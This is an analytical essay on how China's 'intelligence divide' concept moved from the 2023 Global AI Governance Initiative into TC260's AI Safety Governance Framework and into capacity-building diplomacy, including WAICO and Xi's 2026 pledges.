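# The "intelligence divide" as an AI risk in Chinese governance frameworks

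## The term and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

The intelligence divide (智能鸿沟, *zhineng honggou*) is the Chinese policy term for unequal ability to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. It entered Chinese diplomacy in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposed principles for how countries should manage AI together. Since then, a Chinese standards committee has listed the divide as an AI risk, the government has built an aid programme around closing it, and scholars in China and abroad have tried to explain and measure it. UN bodies, development banks and most researchers writing in English call roughly the same inequality the "AI divide".

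Both terms grew out of "digital divide", which means unequal access to the internet and digital devices, and unequal skill in using them. In 1999 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration defined it as the gap between people who had the tools of the information age and people who never had them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from that definition in their review of research on the AI divide.

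Network access is close to a yes-or-no matter, whereas a country can have some of the capabilities AI requires and lack others. A hospital with fast internet and a subscription to a foreign chatbot has crossed the digital divide, but its country may still lack computing power, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. It may also have no engineers who can adapt a model to the local language and diseases, and no regulator with enough staff to test the product and refuse it. A country can buy chips and still have nobody able to audit the systems that run on them. A village without an internet connection is on the wrong side of both divides, since it has no access to AI either.

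Chinese writers apply the idea to countries, regions and social groups, though Chinese diplomats almost always mean countries. Lin and Jia (2024), in *How AIGC shapes the "AI divide"*, use a shorter form of the phrase, 智能沟, for differences in the ability of countries, regions or individuals to use digital resources to take part in development, share in it and develop independently. Wu's *An Overview Analysis of AI Divide* argues that AI has worsened imbalances within China, both between regions and between generations. A 2024 study of social groups, *新型文化资本与智能时代"技术鸿沟"的生成* (on "new cultural capital" and the technological divide), combined survey analysis with interviews and found older people withdrawing from the AI age altogether. Their children made this worse by handling the technology for them, which left no occasion to teach them.

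The divide can narrow at one level while widening at another. For example, a new data centre in a country's capital narrows the country's gap with the United States but may widen the gap between the capital and the countryside. A promise to close "the divide" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which gap it means.

### Before October 2023

The exact phrase 智能鸿沟 is hard to find in Chinese official documents from before the Initiative. The nearest early wording is from 2018, when the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the standing committee of China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, said that avoiding AI's "digital gap" would help make China a global power in science and technology, but did not define the gap. He said much more about China's own lag,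 citing an estimate that its AI capabilities were roughly half those of the United States and a count of some 50,000 AI professionals in China against more than 850,000 in the US.

The English phrase is a little older. Li and colleagues trace "AI divide" to a spring 2018 symposium of the American AI association, but the World Economic Forum's *Checks and Balances of Inclusion Needed to Avert Artificial Intelligence 'Divide'* had already used it in June 2017 for a split between AI haves and have-nots both "within societies and between nations".

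Chinese diplomats had meanwhile been making most of the arguments that they would later attach to the term. In November 2022 China submitted a paper on AI ethics to an arms-control meeting in Geneva, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). In it, China asks governments to ensure that all countries share the benefits of AI, and to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. The main body of the paper doesn't mention a divide. In its 2023 submission to the UN on the Global Digital Compact (a set of principles for digital technology that governments were then negotiating), China still used the ordinary term 数字鸿沟 (digital divide). In July of that year, three months before the Initiative, China's UN ambassador recommended, among other things, equal access to AI for developing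 countries in Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*.

It is unclear whether officials coined 智能鸿沟 or took it from academics. Lin and Jia submitted their article on 18 September 2023, a month before the Initiative appeared, but they revised it in January 2024, so even their use of the shorter form may postdate the official one.

### The final article

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023. It has a preamble and eleven articles, most of them a few sentences long, and mentions the divide once, in the last article. The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes cooperation with developing countries and aid for them, so as to keep bridging 智能鸿沟和治理能力差距 ("the intelligence divide and the gap in governance capacity"). The ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023),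 gives the purpose as "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity".

The official English text uses a single "gap" for both 鸿沟 and 差距. 鸿沟 means a chasm, and Chinese readers will associate it with 数字鸿沟, the digital divide. 差距 is a plainer word for a gap or shortfall. The English therefore loses the named concept, and searching it for "intelligence divide" returns nothing. The same difference appears in a copy of both versions credited to the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (2023), the internet regulator, so the mismatch is not a slip on one website.

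The rest of the article calls for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in global AI governance, and for all countries to have equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules. It then calls for aid and cooperation to close the divide. It specifies no funding, deadline or way of measuring progress, and does not explain what harm would follow if the divide remained.

Other articles in the Initiative address dangers such as terrorist misuse of AI, military uses, theft of personal data and biased algorithms. One proposes a system for testing AI by level of risk and keeping it under human control. None of these articles mentions the divide. The preamble's general reference to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" could include inequality, but nothing in the articles supports that reading. A different body later issued China's list of AI safety risks, which does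 have an entry for the divide.

Chinese diplomats soon gave the half-sentence more weight than its place in the text suggests. In October 2024, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Chinese delegation (2024) described aiding developing countries and bridging the intelligence divide (智能鸿沟) as part of the Initiative's core content. In November 2025, two years after the Initiative's release, China (2025) submitted it to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

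### Equal rights, open source and export controls

Most of the Initiative's political content is in its fourth article, which opens with the principle that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. The mention of "social system" serves China's own interests, since it rules out treating a one-party state as a less legitimate developer of the technology. The Initiative then calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technology as open source. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain.

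The Initiative names no country, but Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened the restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China that it had introduced in October 2022. In Chinese diplomacy, "unilateral coercive measures" is the stock phrase for sanctions and trade restrictions that a state imposes without UN backing. That phrase and the reference to the supply chain are the document's most direct answer to the export controls. The phrase does not appear in the 2022 ethics paper. The objection to exclusive groups already appears there, and it fits the other half of the American policy, which was to bring allies into the restrictions.

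The Initiative's wording here is harsher in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text opposes *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and *maliciously* cutting the supply chain. The official translation omits both adverbs, although the English text of the 2022 paper used the word "malicious".

Open source is a less direct answer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and governments cannot easily stop it at a border. This helps countries without access to the best closed American systems, but running the model still takes chips, and the United States restricts access to them.

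The proposal for a UN institution concerns who writes the rules and has little to do with export controls. China supports only "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up such a body. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, gave the reasoning behind the proposal in a Global Times article, *AI全球治理，应追求"两翼齐飞"* (2024). She noted that Britain and South Korea had hosted safety summits and that several rich countries had founded AI safety institutes. She wrote that safety is not the private property of a club of developed countries, and she wanted governance to run through the UN, where developing countries hold the majority.

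Xiao's article places China among the developing countries that were still lagging in core AI capability and were short of computing power, data, talent and investment. It also lists several respects in which China trailed the United States. On that view, China is itself on the disadvantaged side of a divide, and the Initiative's fourth article is a claim it makes on its own behalf. This fits awkwardly with the eleventh article, where China looks much more like a donor. The phrase "equal rights" appears in both articles and links the two causes, which gives some support to a sceptic's suspicion that the talk of aid is there to win votes for a complaint about chips. But developing countries' shortage of data centres and engineers is real whatever China's motives, and lifting every American restriction on China would not fix it.

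### From 智能鸿沟 to 数智鸿沟

Xi was using a different word by 2026, but in April 2025 he still used the 2023 term, with the adjective "global" added. That month the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi spoke of helping Global South countries build technological capacity and of making a Chinese contribution to closing the 全球智能鸿沟, the global intelligence divide. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the phrase as "heal the global intelligence rift" in its version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

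The divide's position in the text had not changed either. It appears in the closing paragraph on international cooperation, after a separate paragraph on Xi's warning about "unprecedented risks and challenges", which lists monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the remedies. Helen Toner, one of the specialists who commented on the session in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, was struck by how prominent the cooperation paragraph was, and expected the theme to grow as the United States withdrew from international leadership. The readout uses 鸿沟 (divide) only for the Global South's problem, and describes China's own weakness in basic theory and core technology as a 差距, a gap that it must face and work to close.

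The new term 数智鸿沟 appeared in Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It combines the first characters of "digital" (数字) and "intelligence" (智能), so "digital-intelligence divide" is a fair literal translation. The official English version of the speech, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, uses "the AI and digital divides". State media quickly repeated Xi's sentence containing the term. Ren (2026), *人工智能是全人类共同的智慧结晶和宝贵财富*, a commentary for the state broadcaster, quoted it and traced the policy back to the 2023 Initiative. In August, *弥合鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠包容发展* (2026), a People's Daily article on bridging the divide, opened with the same sentence.

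The older terms remained in use. People's Daily's *Jin Li* (2026), an interview with the president of Fudan University, has "Intelligence Divide" in its English headline. China Daily used "AI divide" in Yang (2026), *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*. The summary of *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026), an interview with Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, lists infrastructure, digital and intelligence divides separately. These academics and newspapers do not follow any firm distinction that officials may have drawn between the terms.

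The change from 2025 to 2026 was therefore mostly in the label. The 2026 sentence still calls for cooperation, mentions the Global South and uses the same verb for bridging, but the edits all broaden the wording. In 2025 Xi called for cooperation on AI and "technological" capacity-building; the 2026 sentence drops both qualifiers and adds the digital divide. Under the broader wording, laying cable or connecting schools counts towards the aim, which makes it easier to claim progress and harder to test whether the aim has been met. It also blurs the distinction that made the 2023 term useful, between having a connection and being able to build something with it.

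Xi's more substantial addition is his warning at the end of the sentence against "new historical injustice in AI". Earlier in the speech he had listed the widening divide, along with security and ethics, among the questions humanity must face because of AI. This language is stronger than the Initiative's, which treated the gap only as something to close through aid. Even so, he placed the divide under global governance rather than risk. The risks he listed were loss of control, misuse and other countries' habit of "overstretching the national security concept", a return to the dispute over export controls.

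## The divide as a listed risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Eleven months after the Initiative, the intelligence divide appeared in an official Chinese list of AI safety risks. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts technical standards on security and AI, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. It issued a second version on 15 September 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the Framework comes from the country's internet regulator rather than its diplomats.

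*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as the work of a broad coalition. China's computer emergency response centre released it jointly with TC260, and the acknowledgments list government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The Framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance of the US standards institute NIST, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent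 risks necessary* (2026) that the third version is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

A listed risk therefore affects practice mainly when someone can write a standard for it. It is easy to imagine a standard for labeling synthetic video, but hard to imagine one for a gap between two provinces or countries.

TC260 says one purpose of the Framework's first version was to implement the Initiative, and it published official English translations, which suggests a foreign audience. But Sheehan and Singer think the second version is mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had mainly led to Chinese standards. If they are right, the divide moved in 2024 from a text written for foreign governments to one written mostly for Chinese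 developers and regulators.

### One sentence in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its training data, and the systems it runs on. Application risks come from its use and fall into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical groups. The framework lists the divide as an ethical risk, in section 3.2.4(a). The ethical group is evidently a loose category, since its other two risks are disruption of the traditional social order and AI that seizes control from humans.

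The framework lists the divide in the same entry as discrimination, under a heading that covers both "exacerbating social discrimination and prejudice" and widening the divide. The first sentence under the heading is only about discrimination, describing how AI can analyse people's behaviour, social and economic status and personality, sort them into groups and treat the groups differently. One sentence on the divide follows: "At the same time, the intelligence divide would be expanded among regions."

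The sentence about discrimination describes how profiling leads to labels and labels lead to unequal treatment. The sentence about the divide is linked to it only by "at the same time" and doesn't describe how the divide would arise. Profiling does not explain why one region would fall behind another in its ability to build or run AI.

The official English text uses "intelligence divide", unlike that of the Initiative. "Regions" is less clear, since it could mean parts of China or parts of the world. The first reading fits the rest of the document better, because TC260 lists "nationality and region" as separate grounds of discrimination and elsewhere writes of cooperation across "regions, and nations". But TC260 also says the Framework implements the Initiative, where the divide is between countries. TC260 may have left the word vague on purpose, or may not have thought about it.

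### Remedies for discrimination, and for China's own supply chain

In a table at the end of the framework's first version, TC260 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. The entry on discrimination and the divide has only one technical countermeasure, section 4.2.4(a), under which developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health.

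This is a sensible response to discrimination, which is half of the entry. Suppose a bank's lending model gives applicants from a poor province lower scores because of where they live. Better data and output checks could stop that, but they would not give the province a data centre, engineers, or officials able to test the model. Filtering data might narrow the capability gap a little where a model works badly for speakers of a dialect, but TC260 does not ask for that here.

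The governance measures are broader, and the table assigns the same five to every application risk:

- grading AI systems and managing them by category
- making AI services traceable
- training safety specialists
- public education and industry self-regulation
- international cooperation

The training measure focuses on top talent and advanced fields such as self-driving cars and brain-computer interfaces, and does not mention places that lack specialists.

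The international cooperation measures in section 5.10 look more promising, but nearly all of them concern who takes part in making rules. TC260 proposes working with Belt and Road partners and Global South countries, supporting a UN institution for AI governance, and studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more representation and voice. A seat in the alliance would help a country object to a bad standard, but the section does not offer the computing power or staff the country would need to apply a good one.

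Section 5.5, "To strengthen AI supply chain security", is the measure most likely to spread capability. In it, TC260 proposes sharing AI knowledge, releasing technology as open source, and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. However, the table assigns this measure to the risks of AI systems, not to the divide.

The main risk it addresses is in section 3.1.3(c), where TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions, to disrupt the global supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools. The language closely follows the Initiative's fourth article, and this time the English version keeps the word "maliciously". TC260 separates two problems that Chinese diplomats tend to present together. It classes China's restricted access to foreign chips as an inherent risk of AI systems, with its own countermeasures,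 and unequal capability between regions as an ethical side effect, for which it prescribes checks on bias.

Section 4.1.2(f) of the first version requires anyone supplying AI models and algorithms abroad to comply with export controls. TC260 thus objects to other countries' restrictions while telling Chinese developers to obey China's own. These positions are compatible if China's controls are narrow, but any control on exporting models limits what other countries can receive.

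### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The 2025 revision created an obvious place for the divide by adding a third class of risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project on Chinese standards, describes these "derivative" risks as the wider social and environmental effects of large-scale AI use. They include job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and harm to education and innovation. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning from this class that AI diminishes the value of labour and causes "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first version had mentioned employment only in passing.

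Published accounts of the second version do not show whether TC260 kept the sentence about the divide. SESEC's summary mentions the amplification of bias, the other half of the old heading, but not the divide. The summary is short, so the omission is weak evidence that TC260 removed the entry.

TC260 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application's setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described the revision as a move from a static list of risks to a method covering AI's whole life cycle. The divide fits this method worse than it fitted the list. A regulator can grade a medical chatbot on all three factors, but a gap between two regions is not a property of any one application, and a company could not correct it at any stage of development or deployment.

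In the third version, TC260 turned its attention to robots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 worked under the regulator's guidance with bodies including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and again presents the Framework as carrying out the Initiative. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the class of derivative risks, which it defines as AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, along with possible loss of human control. That definition could cover the divide, though the Chinese text gives only about two pages to these risks and about one to their countermeasures. The official announcement and the press interviews about the new version do not establish whether the divide is among those risks or what remedy TC260 would prescribe.

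The term "intelligence divide" does not appear in the preface, the governance principles or the list of inherent risks. The preface does mention seeking correct answers to four "questions of the era" about AI, most likely a reference to Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, in which he asked about the widening divide, among other questions. In the principles, the passage on international cooperation now names WAICO, the intergovernmental AI organisation founded in Shanghai that July, as a platform for aligning countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

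TC260 again warns that individual countries are using technological monopolies and export controls to block the supply chain. It has added services to the chips, software and tools that those countries might cut off.

When the third version came out, researcher Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, listed help with AI capacity-building in the Global South as a strength of China's approach, along with regulatory sandboxes and rules that change with the technology (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). He gave this help as a reason for other countries to learn from China, but did not connect it to any risk on the list.

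### Gaps within China

If "regions" in the 2024 entry means parts of China, the remedy should be domestic policy. The most important recent policy is the "AI Plus" opinions, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, summarises them as a systematic push to spread AI throughout society, in which innovation leads to applications, which encourage more innovation.

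A policy like this can raise AI use everywhere without narrowing any gap. If, hypothetically, adoption rose from 10% to 40% in a poor province and from 30% to 80% in a rich one, the gap between them would double. A national adoption rate therefore cannot measure progress on the divide. The government would need to compare regions and find out whether firms and hospitals in the poorer ones can adapt and check the systems they use. The institute also says that the technology brings new risks and that industry must build safety into its expansion. This treats spreading AI as the source of a safety problem, whereas the 2024 entry implied that failing to spread it evenly was a safety problem too.

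The Framework itself does a little for individuals. In section 5.9 of the first version, TC260 calls for education on safe AI use in government, businesses and public services, and for greater public awareness of AI's risks. It advises ordinary users to choose reputable providers, read the contract, understand how the service handles data and form realistic expectations of its accuracy. This advice is reasonable for confident users but does little for people who have withdrawn from the technology, like the older people in the 2024 study of social groups.

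The warning about jobs in the second version may matter more for inequality inside China than the divide entry did. It names workers in traditional jobs as the group that stands to lose and gives a reason. But job losses are a different problem from unequal capability, since a factory worker can be skilled with AI and still lose the job to it.

### Does unequal capability belong on a safety list?

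TC260 already accepts part of the case for including the intelligence divide. The supply-chain entry treats dependence on foreign technology as a safety risk because another government can cut off the supply. A country whose hospitals run on a Chinese or American model depends on its supplier in much the same way, and it probably has fewer alternatives than China does. It is hard to see why such dependence would be only an ethical concern for a country like Malawi.

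A second argument is that the divide makes nearly every other risk on the list worse by weakening regulation. Most of the Framework's remedies need skilled people to carry them out. In the first version alone, TC260 asks for risk-based testing, registration of powerful systems, tracking of vulnerabilities and emergency drills. A government without technical staff can copy these rules into law and still be unable to apply them. It then has to trust tests run by the developer or the developer's government. TC260 also warns, in a separate entry, that flaws in a base model pass into products built on it. A country that cannot examine the base model will inherit those flaws without knowing.

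The third version gives a concrete example in its section on cybersecurity. TC260 warns that AI lets attackers mount complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language, while defences built on fixed rules may stop working. It adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, but does not specify whether it means the balance among countries, among companies, or between attackers and defenders. The passage describes how unequal capability can cause harm, which the 2024 entry did not. Attacks become easier to mount against everyone, and those without modern defences suffer most.

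The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, offers some outside support by treating a global divide in AI research and development as a systemic risk. Such risks arise from the wide use of AI across societies, not from the failure or misuse of a single system. This category is close to TC260's later idea of derivative risks. The report's claim is clearer than the 2024 entry because it specifies a gap between countries in the ability to do AI research and development.

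The first argument against listing the intelligence divide as a safety risk is that the entry lacks a mechanism. A list of safety risks is useful when each entry shows how a cause leads to a harm that someone can prevent. Inequality is often unjust without being dangerous in that sense, and calling every bad effect of AI a safety risk makes it harder to decide what to address first. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the framework's second version and already find it unclear how the Party ranks them.

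The Framework also sets no threshold at which a gap becomes unsafe. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that the first version, unlike the EU's AI Act, sorted risks into types without assigning levels of severity. TC260 has since added levels, but they suit AI applications rather than a gap between countries. No party clearly bears responsibility for the gap either. The Framework addresses its technical measures to developers, service providers and users, none of whom can close it. Governments could do more, but TC260 has no authority over foreign governments and little over China's aid budget.

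Other Chinese institutions seem to prefer to treat the divide separately from safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* covers catastrophic risk and misuse under "safety" and the development divide under "inclusiveness". A report from Fudan University calls the intelligence divide a new form of structural inequality, and separates the question of how to prevent risks from how to make AI accessible and affordable to more countries.

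The lack of a threshold is not enough reason to remove the divide from the list, since the first version gave none for AI escaping human control either, and few people would remove that entry. The 2024 sentence also gives no mechanism, which is a more serious fault, but TC260 could fix this by replacing "widening among regions" with a specific danger, such as a government deploying AI in hospitals or power grids when it has nobody able to test it. Regulators could check for that, and training or shared testing facilities would be a suitable remedy. The general gap in wealth, chips and talent would remain a matter for development policy.

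A narrower entry would also make clear, as the present wording does not, that countries with few engineers gain the most from free open-weight models but are the least able to find and patch their flaws. These models are China's main technical offer to countries disadvantaged by the divide. In the framework's first version, TC260 recommended open-source release without reservation. In the second, as Sheehan and Singer show, it warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In the third, it added that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy already in use.

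## Capacity-building diplomacy, from the 2024 UN resolution to WAICO

Chinese diplomats began building a programme to close the intelligence divide before TC260 listed it as a risk. They call this work capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure, technology and institutional help that let a country develop, use and regulate AI itself. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, China's proposal on capacity-building, by consensus. According to Fudan University's July 2026 report, 143 countries co-sponsored or endorsed it.

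The United States was one of the supporters, which shows how little the resolution required. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and this one encouraged governments to help developing countries with AI. It set up no fund and assigned no country a contribution, so any government that wanted to help would pay for its own projects. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. *Narrowing the Gap* (Hussain, 2024), a column in the state magazine Beijing Review, presents the resolution as a departure from "unwarranted export restrictions". The United States was restricting chip sales to China at the time and evidently did not read it that way. The wording on the business environment was too loose for a developing country to hold the United States or China to anything.

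In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York. It contained China's first numerical promise, to hold ten AI training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The rest of the plan offers cooperation on infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, education, data and safety, without specifying amounts. The plan was a unilateral statement, so China would presumably pay for the courses, and no other government could enforce the promise.

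The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was broader and less specific. Premier Li Qiang launched it at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its thirteen points call on governments, companies and researchers everywhere to build infrastructure, share data, write standards and support capacity-building. It is also non-binding and has no budget. The Fudan authors date a shift from principles to projects to this plan, but the projects they describe have separate sponsors, mostly Chinese ministries and companies. At the conference, Li also proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was more consequential than the plan.

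### WAICO on paper and in practice

A year later WAICO had a founding treaty. On 17 June 2026, officials in Beijing were still "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country had formally announced that it would join before 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

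The agreement is the only one of these documents designed to be binding. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, gave a more practical account. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's objectives, and harmonising technical standards, interoperability and support for open source as its main functions. Neither account mentions a duty to supply computing power, training or money, or explains how members will share the costs. Members seem to be committing to take part in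 an institution that will decide later how much help to provide.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it. According to Xinhua, he said that WAICO was still being set up and that China would work to bring it into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November that the foreign ministry in Moscow now had to notify the Chinese government.

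None of these announcements gave a budget, staff numbers or an opening date. Four months is a short time to start an international organisation, so the missing details aren't a sign of failure. But they mean WAICO can't yet take credit for any of the training or technology that China has provided, nearly all of which came through other channels.

### Xi's pledges

Xi came to the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. According to the official English transcript, Xi (2026), *Full text*, he followed his warning about "new historical injustice" with a list of what China would do over the next five years:

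- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes
- develop AI application cooperation centres with six groupings: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. If China spread them evenly over 130 developing countries, roughly the size of the Group of 77 (the developing countries' bloc at the UN), each country would get between seven and eight a year, or about 38 by 2031. If only WAICO's 37 other members received them, each would get 27 a year. Seven well-chosen officials could make a real difference to a small regulator with no technical staff, but they would add very little to the supply of engineers in Nigeria or Indonesia.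 Xi did not specify how long a course would last, and a "seminar" could last from a few days to several weeks.

Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, according to the Fudan paper. That is four times the number Xi pledged, though here too the length and level of the training matter more than the number of people trained.

The conference's closing document, a chair's statement reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), added no commitments. In it, the organisers called for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power". They also qualified the usual appeal for open source, saying that governments should encourage it "in a responsible manner" and respect companies' independent choices. That leaves Alibaba or DeepSeek free to stop releasing their models openly.

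### What China has delivered

The best-documented training is a workshop that opened in Shanghai in October 2025 with 38 participants from 21 countries. According to the Fudan paper, it included visits to research institutes and companies, and sessions on governance, ethics, industry and education. China would need about 26 workshops of that size a year to fill 1,000 places. The workshop was the third in its series and opened about ten weeks before the deadline for the ten courses China promised in 2024. China also runs courses for foreign officials through other ministries and may count those towards the ten, so it may have met the target, but this is hard to check without a published list of the courses.

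MAZU has gone further. By April 2026, according to the same report, China had installed it in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud. This makes Xi's pledge ambiguous. China had met the target of 30 countries three months before he announced it if "use" includes cloud access, but still had 23 countries to go if he meant local installation. Only local installation would do much to narrow the divide as China defines it, and only if local forecasters learn to run and adjust the system themselves.

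The cooperation centres are at an earlier stage. A China–SCO forum had published a plan to build one before the speech, and China had launched an AI development and cooperation centre for BRICS in 2024, so it's unclear how much of this pledge is new. In a People's Daily article on 11 November 2026, Wan Zhe, a researcher at Beijing Normal University's Belt and Road School, urged China to speed up building centres with all six groupings. She also wanted training to move from short courses abroad to a regular supply of people taught at home. The Fudan paper also argues that cooperation must not stop at buying equipment, connecting to platforms or short-term training. Both criticisms come from sympathetic writers in official or semi-official Chinese publications, and they apply rather well to the largest item in Xi's announcement.

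The example closest to the intended capacity-building is a joint China–Laos centre that has worked on computing infrastructure, staff training and a national language model. The centre trained the model, LaoAI, on Lao text and released it in September 2025. The launch does not show whether Lao engineers could maintain the model without Chinese help, which is the important question.

Much of the rest of the delivery record in Fudan's report is commercial. Tencent plans to put more than $150 million into cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai, and Huawei supplies cloud services to Thai government agencies. The report groups such projects with aid as "international public goods". They may well leave the host country better equipped, but the customers pay for the services and the companies expect a return. Counting them as Chinese assistance greatly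 overstates how much the Chinese state has given away.

### A seat at the table, or a bid for influence

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the WAICO signing and endorsed the organisation in a speech the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he said a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Xi made the same case for WAICO, presenting it as an answer to the call of the Global South and saying that AI development should be a symphony and not one country's solo.

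The complaint that developing countries are left out of international AI governance is well founded. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, while seven rich countries were party to all of them.

Outside accounts focus more on what China gains. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, reported that observers saw the speech as a sign that Beijing intends to lead global AI governance amid its rivalry with Washington. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The rhetoric may also have a domestic side. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping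 warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected Xi's phrase to a long-standing Chinese story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

WAICO's independence from the UN is awkward for Beijing, which in 2023 supported only discussions within the UN framework on a new AI institution. China founded WAICO just as the UN was starting a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in the same month as the Shanghai signing. WAICO could still complement these bodies, since neither exists to train people or install systems. If it concentrates on that work, there is little to object to. The more time it spends on rules and standards, the more it competes with UN bodies in which China has much less control over the agenda.

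Standards also raise the strongest suspicions of commercial motives. If WAICO's members adopt specifications that Chinese companies helped to write, Chinese models and cloud systems will fit those members' networks with little adaptation, while competitors will have to adjust theirs. The evidence that WAICO will work on standards comes from the RCC, six of whose members joined WAICO, rather than from WAICO's critics. Common standards can also help buyers, because interoperable systems make it easier to change supplier. Which effect is stronger depends on who drafts the standards and whether members can refuse them, and WAICO has not yet produced any.

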